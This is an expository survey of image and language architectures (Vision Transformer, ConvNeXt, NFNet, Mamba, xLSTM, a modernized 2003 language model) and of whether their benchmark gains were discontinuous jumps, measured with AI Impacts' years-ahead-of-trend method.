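Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer to translate sentences, but attention works on any list of items, so other researchers tried it on images. Some also retrained older architectures with newer methods. These experiments help show whether an accuracy score depends on one architecture. If two different networks reach the same score with the same data and training compute, neither design was necessary for that score.

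### Image patches as tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unchanged transformer to photographs. Their *Vision Transformer*, or ViT, uses square patches of the image as tokens because using every pixel would take far too much computation. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so with one token per pixel, each attention head would need about 2.5 billion scores.

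1. The program cuts the image into 14 × 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide and high. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.
2. It multiplies these values by learned weights to turn each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base model and 1,024 in the large one.
3. It adds a learned position signal to each token and puts one extra token at the front.
4. A transformer encoder processes all 197 tokens together, and a last layer turns the extra token's output into a probability for each category.

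Each head now needs only about 39,000 scores.

Unlike a convolutional network, ViT has very few built-in assumptions about images. Its attention layers connect all the patches, and at the start of training the position signals contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from examples. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position signals, and so did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the early layers mainly used information from nearby patches, much as convolutional filters do, while others already used information from most of the image.

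### Accuracy by size of training set

Learning these patterns takes a lot of images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three collections and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues had already done the same with a very wide ResNet, a convolutional network, in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). The largest collection is Google's JFT-300M, whose labels were assigned automatically, and about 20% of them are unreliable. The table gives top-1 accuracy, which is 100% minus top-1 error.

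| Pretraining images | ViT-Base (86 million weights) | ViT-Large (307 million) | ViT-Huge (632 million) | ResNet (928 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | – | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

With 1.3 million images, the ResNet led by more than three points, and the large ViT did worse than the base one, a sign of overfitting. With 14 million images the gap almost disappeared, and with 303 million the largest ViT was ahead.

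The comparison is uneven because the ResNet was larger, used more training compute and was fine-tuned on higher-resolution images. A second experiment varied only the number of images, by training on random subsets of JFT-300M. A 50-layer ResNet did much better than a ViT of about the same speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but worse with 90 million or more.

ViT barely raised the accuracy record. Its best result was 88.55%, and the best convolutional network had already reached 88.4% or 88.5%, depending on the version. The clearest gain, as in translation in 2017, was in the computation needed for training. ViT took 2,500 core-days to pretrain on Google's TPU chips, while the convolutional network took 12,300.

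Part of that difference could come from the training methods, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained ViTs and ResNets of many sizes on the same images. The ResNets needed two to four times as much compute as the ViTs to reach the same average accuracy on five test sets. On ImageNet, for example, a ViT reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while a ResNet needed 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 87.2%.

Hybrid networks, which feed a ResNet's feature maps to a transformer as tokens, did best when compute was limited. One reached 84.9% accuracy with 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while a pure ViT reached 84.2% with twice as much. The advantage disappeared in larger models.

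### Convolutional networks with newer training methods

ViT's weakness on small datasets came largely from how it was trained. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon countered the claim that transformers need huge datasets. Their version, DeiT, could learn partly by imitating a trained convolutional network, a technique called *distillation*. With DeiT's training methods, a base-size ViT reached 81.8% accuracy using only ImageNet, about four points more than the original. Better training raised a large ViT's accuracy by about six points.

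Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, did the reverse by changing a 50-layer ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer, without adding attention. They modelled the changes on Swin, a vision transformer that already borrows from convolutional networks by applying attention within small windows of the image.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
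| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Newer training methods | 78.8% |
| More of the layers in the third stage | 79.4% |
| Non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Filters that each use one feature map, in wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| One nonlinearity per block | 81.3% |
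| Fewer and simpler steps that rescale the outputs | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |

The small Swin transformer scored 81.3%. Changes in training methods alone produced 2.7 of the 5.9 points the ResNet gained. These changes included 300 passes through the images instead of 90, a newer version of gradient descent and more data augmentation. A 2015 ResNet score obtained with the older training methods is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much attention improves accuracy.

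The rest of the gain came from design changes. Liu and colleagues took them all from vision transformers, although earlier convolutional networks had used each one separately. The transformer's design choices thus also helped a network without attention. The 0.7-point lead over Swin is less certain evidence, because the team chose the changes using the same ImageNet images on which it reported the final score.

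The finished network, ConvNeXt, also did slightly better than Swin in larger versions with nearly equal amounts of computation.

| Training images | Operations per image | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.5 billion | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet | 8.7 billion | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet | 15.4 billion | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| 14 million images, then ImageNet | 15.4 billion | 85.2% | 85.8% |
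| 14 million images, then ImageNet | 34 billion | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| The same, at higher resolution | 101–104 billion | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Plain ViTs keep the same number of patches from the first layer to the last, and a version of ConvNeXt built the same way scored about as well. At three model sizes, ConvNeXt scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, while ViT scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%.

ConvNeXt was trained on at most 14 million images, so transformers might still pull ahead when trained on far more. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* with NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021. They pretrained it on about 4 billion labelled images, in runs of 400 to 110,000 core hours on a later TPU chip, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

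| Network | Type | Pretraining, TPU-v4 core hours | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 (estimate) | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 (estimate) | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 (estimate) | 90.45% |

With more augmentation during fine-tuning, NFNet reached 90.4%. The best NFNet without extra images had reached 86.8%, so pretraining on billions of images added several points, while the choice between these architectures changed accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most.

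Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from earlier papers, in which the networks had been trained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection. They estimated the core hours from the speed of the original code, and they note that NFNet was tuned for the newer chip and is less efficient on others. Given these differences, a gap of a tenth of a point doesn't show which kind of network is better, but the finding that convolutional networks can reach about 90% still holds.

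This result is compatible with ViT's earlier two- to four-fold advantage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViT with a slightly modified ResNet, and Smith and colleagues point out that many papers on vision transformers use this old baseline. A better convolutional design could close a gap of that size. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports the highest score in this group, 90.88%, from a network that combines convolution and attention and was pretrained on the 3-billion-image collection.

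### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Convolutional networks and transformers have continued to overtake each other on ImageNet by small margins. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) reported a purely convolutional network that beat a strong vision transformer, TransNeXt, by 0.4 to 0.8 points at three sizes, with fewer weights and less computation. A few months later, *ViT-5* (2026) compared networks of similar size and computation, and reported 86.0% for an updated ViT trained only on ImageNet, against 85.5% for the best convolutional network. An NFNet had already reached 86.8%, but with larger images.

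*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) also replaces attention, in this case inside a vision transformer, with very large filters that change with the input. A network with 22 million weights scored 81.5% with these filters and 81.8% with attention. A version that alternated the two kinds of layer scored within 0.1 points of the attention version with about 40% less computation.

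Most of the largest general-purpose image models are transformers. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a ViT with 7 billion weights that learned from images without labels, and every model in its comparison of the strongest public image encoders is also a ViT. The comparison is good evidence of what developers build, but it includes no convolutional network of that size, so we can't tell from it whether one would do worse. Convolutional networks are still useful on small devices. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv3's developers distilled the 7-billion-weight transformer into ConvNeXt models with 29 to 198 million weights.

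How a network is trained also seems to matter more than its type for other uses. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tests how well a simple formula can recover finger measurements from a network's internal numbers. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, the formula explained 40.5% of the variation in the measurements with a ConvNeXt and 37.9% with a larger ViT. Pretraining the ConvNeXt on the 14-million-image collection raised this to 45.5%. Several ViTs trained without labels, or on images paired with text, reached about 55%.

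Convolutional networks can still have a large advantage on small, specialized datasets. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared a convolutional network with a ViT of about the same size, using each in the same object detector on aerial and satellite images. The convolutional version led by 11 points on a standard measure of detection accuracy on one dataset, but the gap narrowed on a larger one. However, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports that ViTs gain more from pretraining, so a comparison that ignores pretraining can wrongly favour convolutional networks.

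### A 2003 language model with modern methods

For text, *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) modernized a 2003 design that uses neither recurrence nor attention. The original joins the numbers representing the last five words into one list and passes it through a single hidden layer to predict the next word. The new version has 16 layers, a longer window of preceding words, residual connections, dropout and a newer training algorithm. Its final form also adds a rough summary of the text before the window.

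All the models below trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Weights | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216 | 5.38 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 | 4.85 |
| Modernized, window only | 146 million | 41.9 | 3.74 |
| Modernized, with summary of earlier text | 148 million | 31.7 | 3.46 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 | 3.22 |

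The final version closed 96% of the gap to the transformer in perplexity, or 89% in loss. Without the summary, which changes what the network can use, it closed 76% of the gap in loss. Increasing size alone helped much less. The enlarged original had more weights than the transformer, but its perplexity was still 128. The improvements also depended on one another. Without residual connections, the 16-layer network had a perplexity of 660, far worse than the original with one hidden layer.

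Most of the remaining gap came from the transformer's better use of distant words. When Sun and Iyyer gave both networks fewer than 20 words of context, the modernized network predicted better than the transformer. With more context, the transformer kept improving while the modernized network levelled off. On LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the whole passage, the modernized network was right 0.4% of the time and the transformer 30.6%. On ordinary passages from the same source, the scores were 30.5% and 35.8%. An average over all words therefore didn't show that the modernized network almost always failed when a prediction depended on the whole passage.

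However, the old design was useful inside a transformer. Replacing only the first attention layer with the 2003 method of joining neighbouring words lowered perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

An LSTM trains slowly because its gates depend on its own output at the previous step. Two newer families remove that dependence. In their simplest form, the memory c follows the rule

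c_t = a_t × c_{t−1} + u_t

where the network computes a_t, the share of the old memory to keep, and u_t, the new content, from the input alone. It can work out all these values at once, and a computer can then merge neighbouring steps before it knows the memory they start from. Suppose one step multiplies the memory by 0.9 and adds 1, and the next multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 2. Together they multiply it by 0.45 and add 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5. Merging steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, gives the memory at every position of a 50-word sentence in six rounds instead of 50. The tanh in an ordinary recurrent network rules this out, because two steps with a tanh between them do not reduce to one multiplication and one addition.

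*State-space models* use this kind of rule with many numbers in the memory. The earlier ones kept the same share of the memory at every step, which made them fast but less effective on text, where some words, such as names, may matter for pages and others hardly at all. *Mamba* (2023) introduced selective models, which vary what they keep according to the input. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that in the second version, Mamba-2, the memory fades at each step by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. This works much like an LSTM's forget gate. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and *Mamba* reports that results on real data improve as sequences lengthen to a million steps.

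*xLSTM* (2024) updates the LSTM in two ways. One version, the sLSTM, still feeds its output back into its gates, so it has to work step by step. The other, the mLSTM, drops this feedback and can train in parallel. It also replaces the list of numbers in the cell with a table, C, which stores values under keys:

C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × v_t k_tᵀ

Here f and i are the forget and input gates, and v and k are a value and a key like those in a transformer. To look something up, the network multiplies the table by a query and divides by a number that tracks how much of the stored material matches the query. Suppose all gates are 1 and the table holds one value under the key (1, 0) and another under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns the first value exactly. If the network then stores a third value under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns a mixture of 62.5% of the first value and 37.5% of the third.

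This mixing occurs because the memory has a fixed size. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) puts the mLSTM's memory at d² + d numbers per layer, where d is the length of a key. With d = 1,024, that is about 1.05 million numbers, however long the text. A standard transformer layer of the same width stores a key and a value for every token, or 2,048 numbers per token, so it stores more than the mLSTM after about 512 tokens. This lets the transformer look up an exact name or figure from much earlier, whereas a recurrent network can do so only if it kept that detail before knowing it would be needed. However, the recurrent network's computation per token stays constant as the text grows.

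The length of the text also affects comparisons at equal training compute. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares 380 training runs of xLSTM with 292 of a transformer like Meta's Llama models, and describes xLSTM's performance as competitive. In both architectures, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, and that proportion holds even when a model trains on far more text per weight than usual. Longer training passages favour xLSTM, because the transformer then uses more of a fixed amount of compute on attention and trains on fewer tokens, while xLSTM trains on as many as before.

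Hybrid networks use attention in only some layers to try to get both advantages. The few attention layers can look up exact details, and the other layers process the rest of the text or image with less computation.

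## Measuring the jumps against earlier trends

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on how fast scores were improving before it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a gain by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure AlexNet was three to six years ahead of its trend, depending on how one expresses the error. The first transformers were one or two years ahead on some language benchmarks and not ahead on others.

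### Years of progress at the old rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a calculation with three steps.

1. Take the records before the new one and work out the average yearly progress between the first and the last.
2. Divide the new gain by that yearly rate. The result is the number of years the gain would have taken at the old pace.
3. Subtract the years that really passed since the last record.

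Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a long pause followed by a catch-up from counting as a jump, so a century without improvement followed by a century's worth of progress all at once gives a result of zero.

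AI Impacts calls a result a *discontinuity* if it is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and a large discontinuity if it is at least 100 years ahead. It usually treats the earlier trend as linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and favours exponential in doubtful cases. It does not assume that progress will stay fast after a single jump, so it starts a new trend only after a second fast step.

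The calculation gives a number even when the earlier trend is unclear, so the researchers also use their judgement. They call a discontinuity *robust* only if the trend was clear enough that the new record falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. When the earlier data points are few or scattered, a new record that misses the trend line is not very surprising.

These thresholds suit technologies with long histories, such as ships and bridges. They are hard to meet in AI, where ten years is longer than the ImageNet classification competition lasted. A gain can arrive five years early and change what a whole field works on without counting as a discontinuity.

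### AlexNet

The best top-5 errors in the first three ImageNet contests were 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. AI Impacts applied its method to these figures on three scales. The table shows the arithmetic.

| Scale | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | 2012 gain in years at the 2011 rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
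| Logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The last column rounds to three, four and six years, all below the ten-year threshold. Steady progress means that the error falls by the same number of points each year on the first scale, and by the same percentage on the second. The third scale is the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of images per mistake. It rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012, and steady progress means adding the same amount to it each year. AI Impacts considers the second and third scales more plausible, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

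All three results depend on one year of earlier progress. AI Impacts describes the shape of the trend before AlexNet as "entirely ambiguous", and its method requires at least two earlier data points, so this case only just qualifies. A small change in the 2011 figure makes a large difference:

| Best error in 2011 | Years ahead, error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
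| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

If the best 2011 entry had been one point worse, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold on one scale. A difference of that size could easily come from the organisers' changes to the categories.

Two other comparisons avoid the change of categories, and both make the jump smaller. On the 2010 test images, the error fell from 28.2% to 25.7% with a system published in 2011, and then to 17.0% with a single AlexNet. The same arithmetic on the raw error puts AlexNet 2.5 years ahead of the trend. On the 2012 test images, the best entry using the older methods improved from 26.2% in 2012 to 22.4% in 2013. If the older methods normally improved by 3.8 points a year, AlexNet's 9.4-point gain put it only about a year and a half ahead. However, that pace comes from the year after the jump, which may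 have made teams work harder.

Older tests can't extend the trend back much. PASCAL VOC had run every year since 2005, but it had far fewer categories and a different scoring rule, so nobody can convert a PASCAL score from 2007 into an ImageNet error rate. Caltech 101, an even older test, had 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 images of each.

AI Impacts sometimes uses a trend from a related record. It had no complete history of ship sizes when it assessed the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships. That works because the largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest navy ship. PASCAL VOC and ImageNet results have no such link. A PASCAL trend could indicate whether 2011 was an unusually slow year for the older methods, but not how many points of improvement to expect on ImageNet in a normal year.

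The years after 2012 show how much the scale matters. The next table repeats the calculation for each later winner, using the average rate since 2010 as the earlier trend. A negative number means progress was slower than that average.

| Year | Best error | Years ahead, error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
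| 2014 | 6.7% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | −0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

As with the yearly falls in error, 2012 looks like a single jump on the first scale and the start of faster progress on the other two. A claim that AlexNet "broke the trend" is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

### Jumps in other technologies

AlexNet was one of 21 case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. The studies covered 38 trends, including bridge spans and the price of books.

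| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. They include the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of a short message. Five other events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of ten to 100 years. AlexNet's jump of three to six years was smaller than any of these.

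In the table, 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because it looked for trends in which people already suspected a jump. Even in these selected trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. AI Impacts also warns that its data probably contain many small errors.

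Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. For the other 68, the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to extrapolate well, so failing to predict them would not be surprising. AlexNet would almost certainly have been in this second group if its result had been more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

The choice of curve can matter far more than it does for ImageNet. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if earlier ship sizes followed a straight line or an exponential. But the growth of navy ships had been accelerating and fits a hyperbola better, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The choice of what to measure also matters. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

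AI Impacts found 73 jumps across 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of a ship, but only two across six trends in how well a product does its job. Accuracy on a benchmark is arguably closer to the second kind of measure. Six trends are too few to rely on, but the other AI trend in the study fits the pattern, since the rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

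A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (conducting electricity without resistance) by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Progress on ImageNet also seems to have sped up after 2012, though by much less, at least on the logarithmic and reciprocal scales.

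### Speech and translation

The same arithmetic gives results of a similar size for recurrent networks, and smaller ones for the first transformers.

| New record | Earlier records | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds, LSTM, 2013: 17.7% error | 24.4% in 2008, about 21% in 2012 | 3 |
| English to French, averaged LSTMs, 2016: 41.2 BLEU | 37.0 in 2014, 37.5 in 2015 | 6 |
| English to German, transformer, 2017: 28.4 BLEU | 20.7 in 2014, 26.4 in early 2017 | 1 |
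| English to French, transformer, 2017: 41.8 or 41.0 BLEU | 37.0 in 2014, 41.3 in early 2017 | Less than 1 |

The six-year figure for French is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. It divides a gain of 3.7 BLEU by the previous year's gain of half a point, which is too small to measure reliably. It also mixes two methods, because the 2014 record belonged to a phrase-based system and the best neural system was still behind it, at 34.8 BLEU.

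Among neural systems alone, the best score rose from 34.8 in 2014 to 37.5 in 2015 and 41.2 in 2016. The gains were 2.7 and 3.7 points, so the 2016 result was less than half a year ahead of the neural trend. Neural translation had been improving quickly for at least two years, but the overall record barely moved until neural systems had overtaken the phrase-based ones.

A list of records therefore leaves out a new method until it becomes the best. The record then follows the new method's faster trend, so the change looks sudden. Something similar probably happened on ImageNet, where convolutional networks had been improving on smaller tests before anyone entered them in a large one. Someone who had tracked each method separately would have been less surprised by both results than someone who had tracked only the record.

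### Penn Treebank

Text prediction has a longer series of results than ImageNet had in 2012. The oldest of the standard tests is the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with 929,000 training words, according to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*. Researchers simplified the text by converting it to lowercase, removing punctuation, replacing every number with the letter N, and replacing every word outside the 10,000 most common with a single marker.

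The table lists the main records and one transformer that did not set one. The dates and most of the scores come from OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word*, and the earliest scores come from Stephen Merity and colleagues' *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017). "Extra data" means the model also learned from text outside the benchmark.

| Date | System | Architecture | Extra data | Perplexity | Loss |
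|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2012 | Counts of up to five words in a row | None | No | 141.2 | 4.95 |
| 2012 | Plain recurrent network | Recurrent | No | 124.7 | 4.83 |
| 2012 | Recurrent network with topic information, word counts and a cache | Recurrent | No | 92.0 | 4.52 |
| September 2014 | Large LSTM with dropout | Recurrent | No | 78.4 | 4.36 |
| July 2016 | Recurrent highway network | Recurrent | No | 65.4 | 4.18 |
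| November 2016 | Memory cell found by automated search | Recurrent | No | 62.4 | 4.13 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM with a cache | Recurrent | No | 52.8 | 3.97 |
| November 2017 | AWD-LSTM-MoS | Recurrent | No | 47.7 | 3.86 |
| September 2018 | FRAGE | Recurrent | No | 46.5 | 3.84 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL (not a record) | Transformer | No | 54.6 | 4.00 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | Yes | 35.8 | 3.58 |
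| April 2019 | BERT-Large-CAS | Transformer | Yes | 31.3 | 3.44 |
| September 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM (record without extra data) | Recurrent | No | 44.8 | 3.80 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Transformer | Yes | 20.5 | 3.02 |

The table leaves out one LSTM with a perplexity of 46.3. Its listed date is August 2017, but it uses a method from November 2017, so the score must come from a later version of the paper.

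Much of the progress up to 2017 came from better ways to prevent overfitting. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Zaremba and colleagues report a perplexity of 114.5 for their best LSTM without dropout, slightly worse than the result a plain recurrent network with topic information reached in 2012. Dropout let them train an LSTM with 1,500 units per layer instead of 200, and perplexity fell to 78.4. Switching to LSTMs did little on this benchmark until researchers could train large ones without overfitting its training set of less than a million words.

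The 2017 record has a similar explanation. Merity and colleagues used an ordinary three-layer LSTM and focused on training it well. Their most important change was to randomly zero some of the weights connecting one step's memory to the next during training. Without this, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9. Even without a cache, their network beat one whose memory cell was designed by automated search, which had scored 62.4 with more than twice as many weights.

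One participant in an online debate about whether AI progress comes in jumps cited this benchmark as evidence that transformers made little difference to text prediction. The participant claimed that progress had been roughly smooth since at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models appeared. The table supports only part of this claim. The loss fell by about 0.11 a year between September 2014 and November 2016, then by 0.27 in the following year. Over the next 22 months, the best score without extra data improved by only 0.06.

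The year to November 2017 was thus the fastest, about a year and a half ahead of the trend, and progress then almost stopped. Transformers caused neither change, since the first one on OpenCodePapers' list dates from January 2019, and it did worse than the best LSTMs. Penn Treebank scores from 2017 and 2018 therefore can't show whether transformers caused a jump.

Transformer-XL trailed partly because several of the LSTM records used *dynamic evaluation* and it did not. In dynamic evaluation, the program keeps adjusting the network's weights during the test, using the text the network has just predicted. But the best single LSTM without dynamic evaluation had already reached 52.4 in August 2018, so Transformer-XL was still about two points behind.

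The record fell quickly once models could use extra data. GPT-2 lowered the loss by 0.26 in five months, compared with an earlier trend of 0.13 a year, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The comparison is not like for like, because GPT-2 had learned from far more text than the LSTMs. The participant in the debate also acknowledged that progress may have sped up after 2017, which Ho and colleagues later tested statistically.

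### WikiText-103 and One Billion Word

Two larger benchmarks show what transformers did when all systems learned from the same text. WikiText-103 contains about 103 million words from Wikipedia articles and keeps the articles whole. Its vocabulary has 267,735 words, so it includes many names and technical terms. OpenCodePapers lists these scores:

| Date | System | Architecture | Extra data | Perplexity | Loss |
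|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | LSTM | Recurrent | No | 48.7 | 3.89 |
| December 2016 | LSTM with a cache of 2,000 words | Recurrent | No | 40.8 | 3.71 |
| December 2016 | Gated convolutional network | Convolutional | No | 37.2 | 3.62 |
| March 2018 | Quasi-recurrent network | Recurrent and convolutional | No | 33.0 | 3.50 |
| March 2018 | LSTM with several added memories | Recurrent | No | 29.2 | 3.37 |
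| September 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | Transformer | No | 18.7 | 2.93 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | Transformer | No | 18.3 | 2.91 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | Yes | 17.5 | 2.86 |
| April 2019 | Transformer-XL with dynamic evaluation | Transformer | No | 16.4 | 2.80 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Transformer | Yes | 10.8 | 2.38 |

Here perplexity fell sharply in late 2018, from 29.2 to 18.7 in six months, after taking 15 months to fall from 37.2 to 29.2. By AI Impacts' method, the transformer was 1.8 years ahead of the trend in loss and 1.1 years ahead in perplexity. The earlier trend is again short, with only two dates before the transformer. If the trend starts from the plain LSTM's 48.7 instead of the convolutional network's 37.2, the lead in loss shrinks to about seven months.

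The transformer from Baevski and Auli's *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018) represents common words with longer lists of numbers than rare ones. Its score of 18.7 also depended on training with passages of 3,072 tokens, while the paper's other experiments used 512. NLP-progress lists 20.5 for what appears to be an earlier version of this work. With that figure, the transformer would be 1.3 years ahead in loss instead of 1.8.

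Not every expert's view of the field changed immediately after this result. Two months later, *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models* (2018) still named the quasi-recurrent network, which combines convolution with a simple recurrent step, as the best method for predicting words.

One Billion Word is larger again, with 829 million tokens of news text. OpenCodePapers gives its scores:

| Date | System | Architecture | Extra data | Perplexity | Loss |
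|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Recurrent network with counts of up to nine words | Recurrent | No | 51.3 | 3.94 |
| February 2016 | Large LSTM | Recurrent | No | 30.0 | 3.40 |
| February 2016 | Ten LSTMs and another model, averaged | Recurrent | No | 23.7 | 3.17 |
| January 2017 | LSTM with a mixture of experts | Recurrent | No | 28.0 | 3.33 |
| September 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | Transformer | No | 23.0 | 3.14 |
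| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | Transformer | No | 21.8 | 3.08 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (not a record) | Transformer | Other text only | 42.2 | 3.74 |

LSTMs produced the largest fall in loss on this benchmark, between 2013 and 2016. Among single models, the loss fell by 0.19 a year from December 2013 to January 2017. Baevski and Auli's transformer lowered it by another 0.20 after 20 months, which was about eight months behind the trend. It beat the 2016 record for averaged models by less than a point.

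However, the transformer had far fewer weights, which a table of perplexities does not show. Baevski and Auli matched an ensemble of more than ten models with a single network of about a billion weights, while OpenCodePapers lists 43 billion for the ensemble.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Training set size explains part of the difference. Transformer-XL appears on all three benchmarks, with 24 million weights for Penn Treebank, 257 million for WikiText-103 and 800 million for One Billion Word.

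| Benchmark | Training text | Best single LSTM before it | Transformer-XL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million words | 52.4 | 54.6 | 4% higher |
| WikiText-103 | About 103 million words | 29.2 | 18.3 | 37% lower |
| One Billion Word | 829 million tokens | 28.0 | 21.8 | 22% lower |

On Penn Treebank, even the small version has about 26 weights for every training word, so the main problem is overfitting, which LSTM researchers had spent years working on. The LSTM's design probably helped too, since it processes words in order, while the transformer has to learn how to use position. The Vision Transformer had a similar weakness on small collections of images. With more text, a larger network can learn without memorizing, and the LSTM's advantage disappears.

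But if size alone determined the gain, it would have been largest on One Billion Word, which has eight times as much text as WikiText-103. The gain there was smaller, probably because the sentences are in random order. A model cannot use earlier sentences to predict the next word, so a transformer's ability to draw on distant words helps little. It helps more on WikiText-103, which contains whole articles. Sun and Iyyer's comparison of a modernized 2003 network with a transformer supports this explanation, since the transformer was better only when both could use more than about 20 words of context.

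Experiments with caches give separate evidence that the kind of text matters. A *cache* stores each recent word with the state of the network's memory when that word appeared, and raises the probability of words whose stored state is similar to the current one. This helps the network predict a name that has already come up in an article. Merity and colleagues added a cache to their LSTM on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words.

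| Benchmark | Without cache | With cache | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 52.8 | 0.08 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 52.0 | 0.24 |

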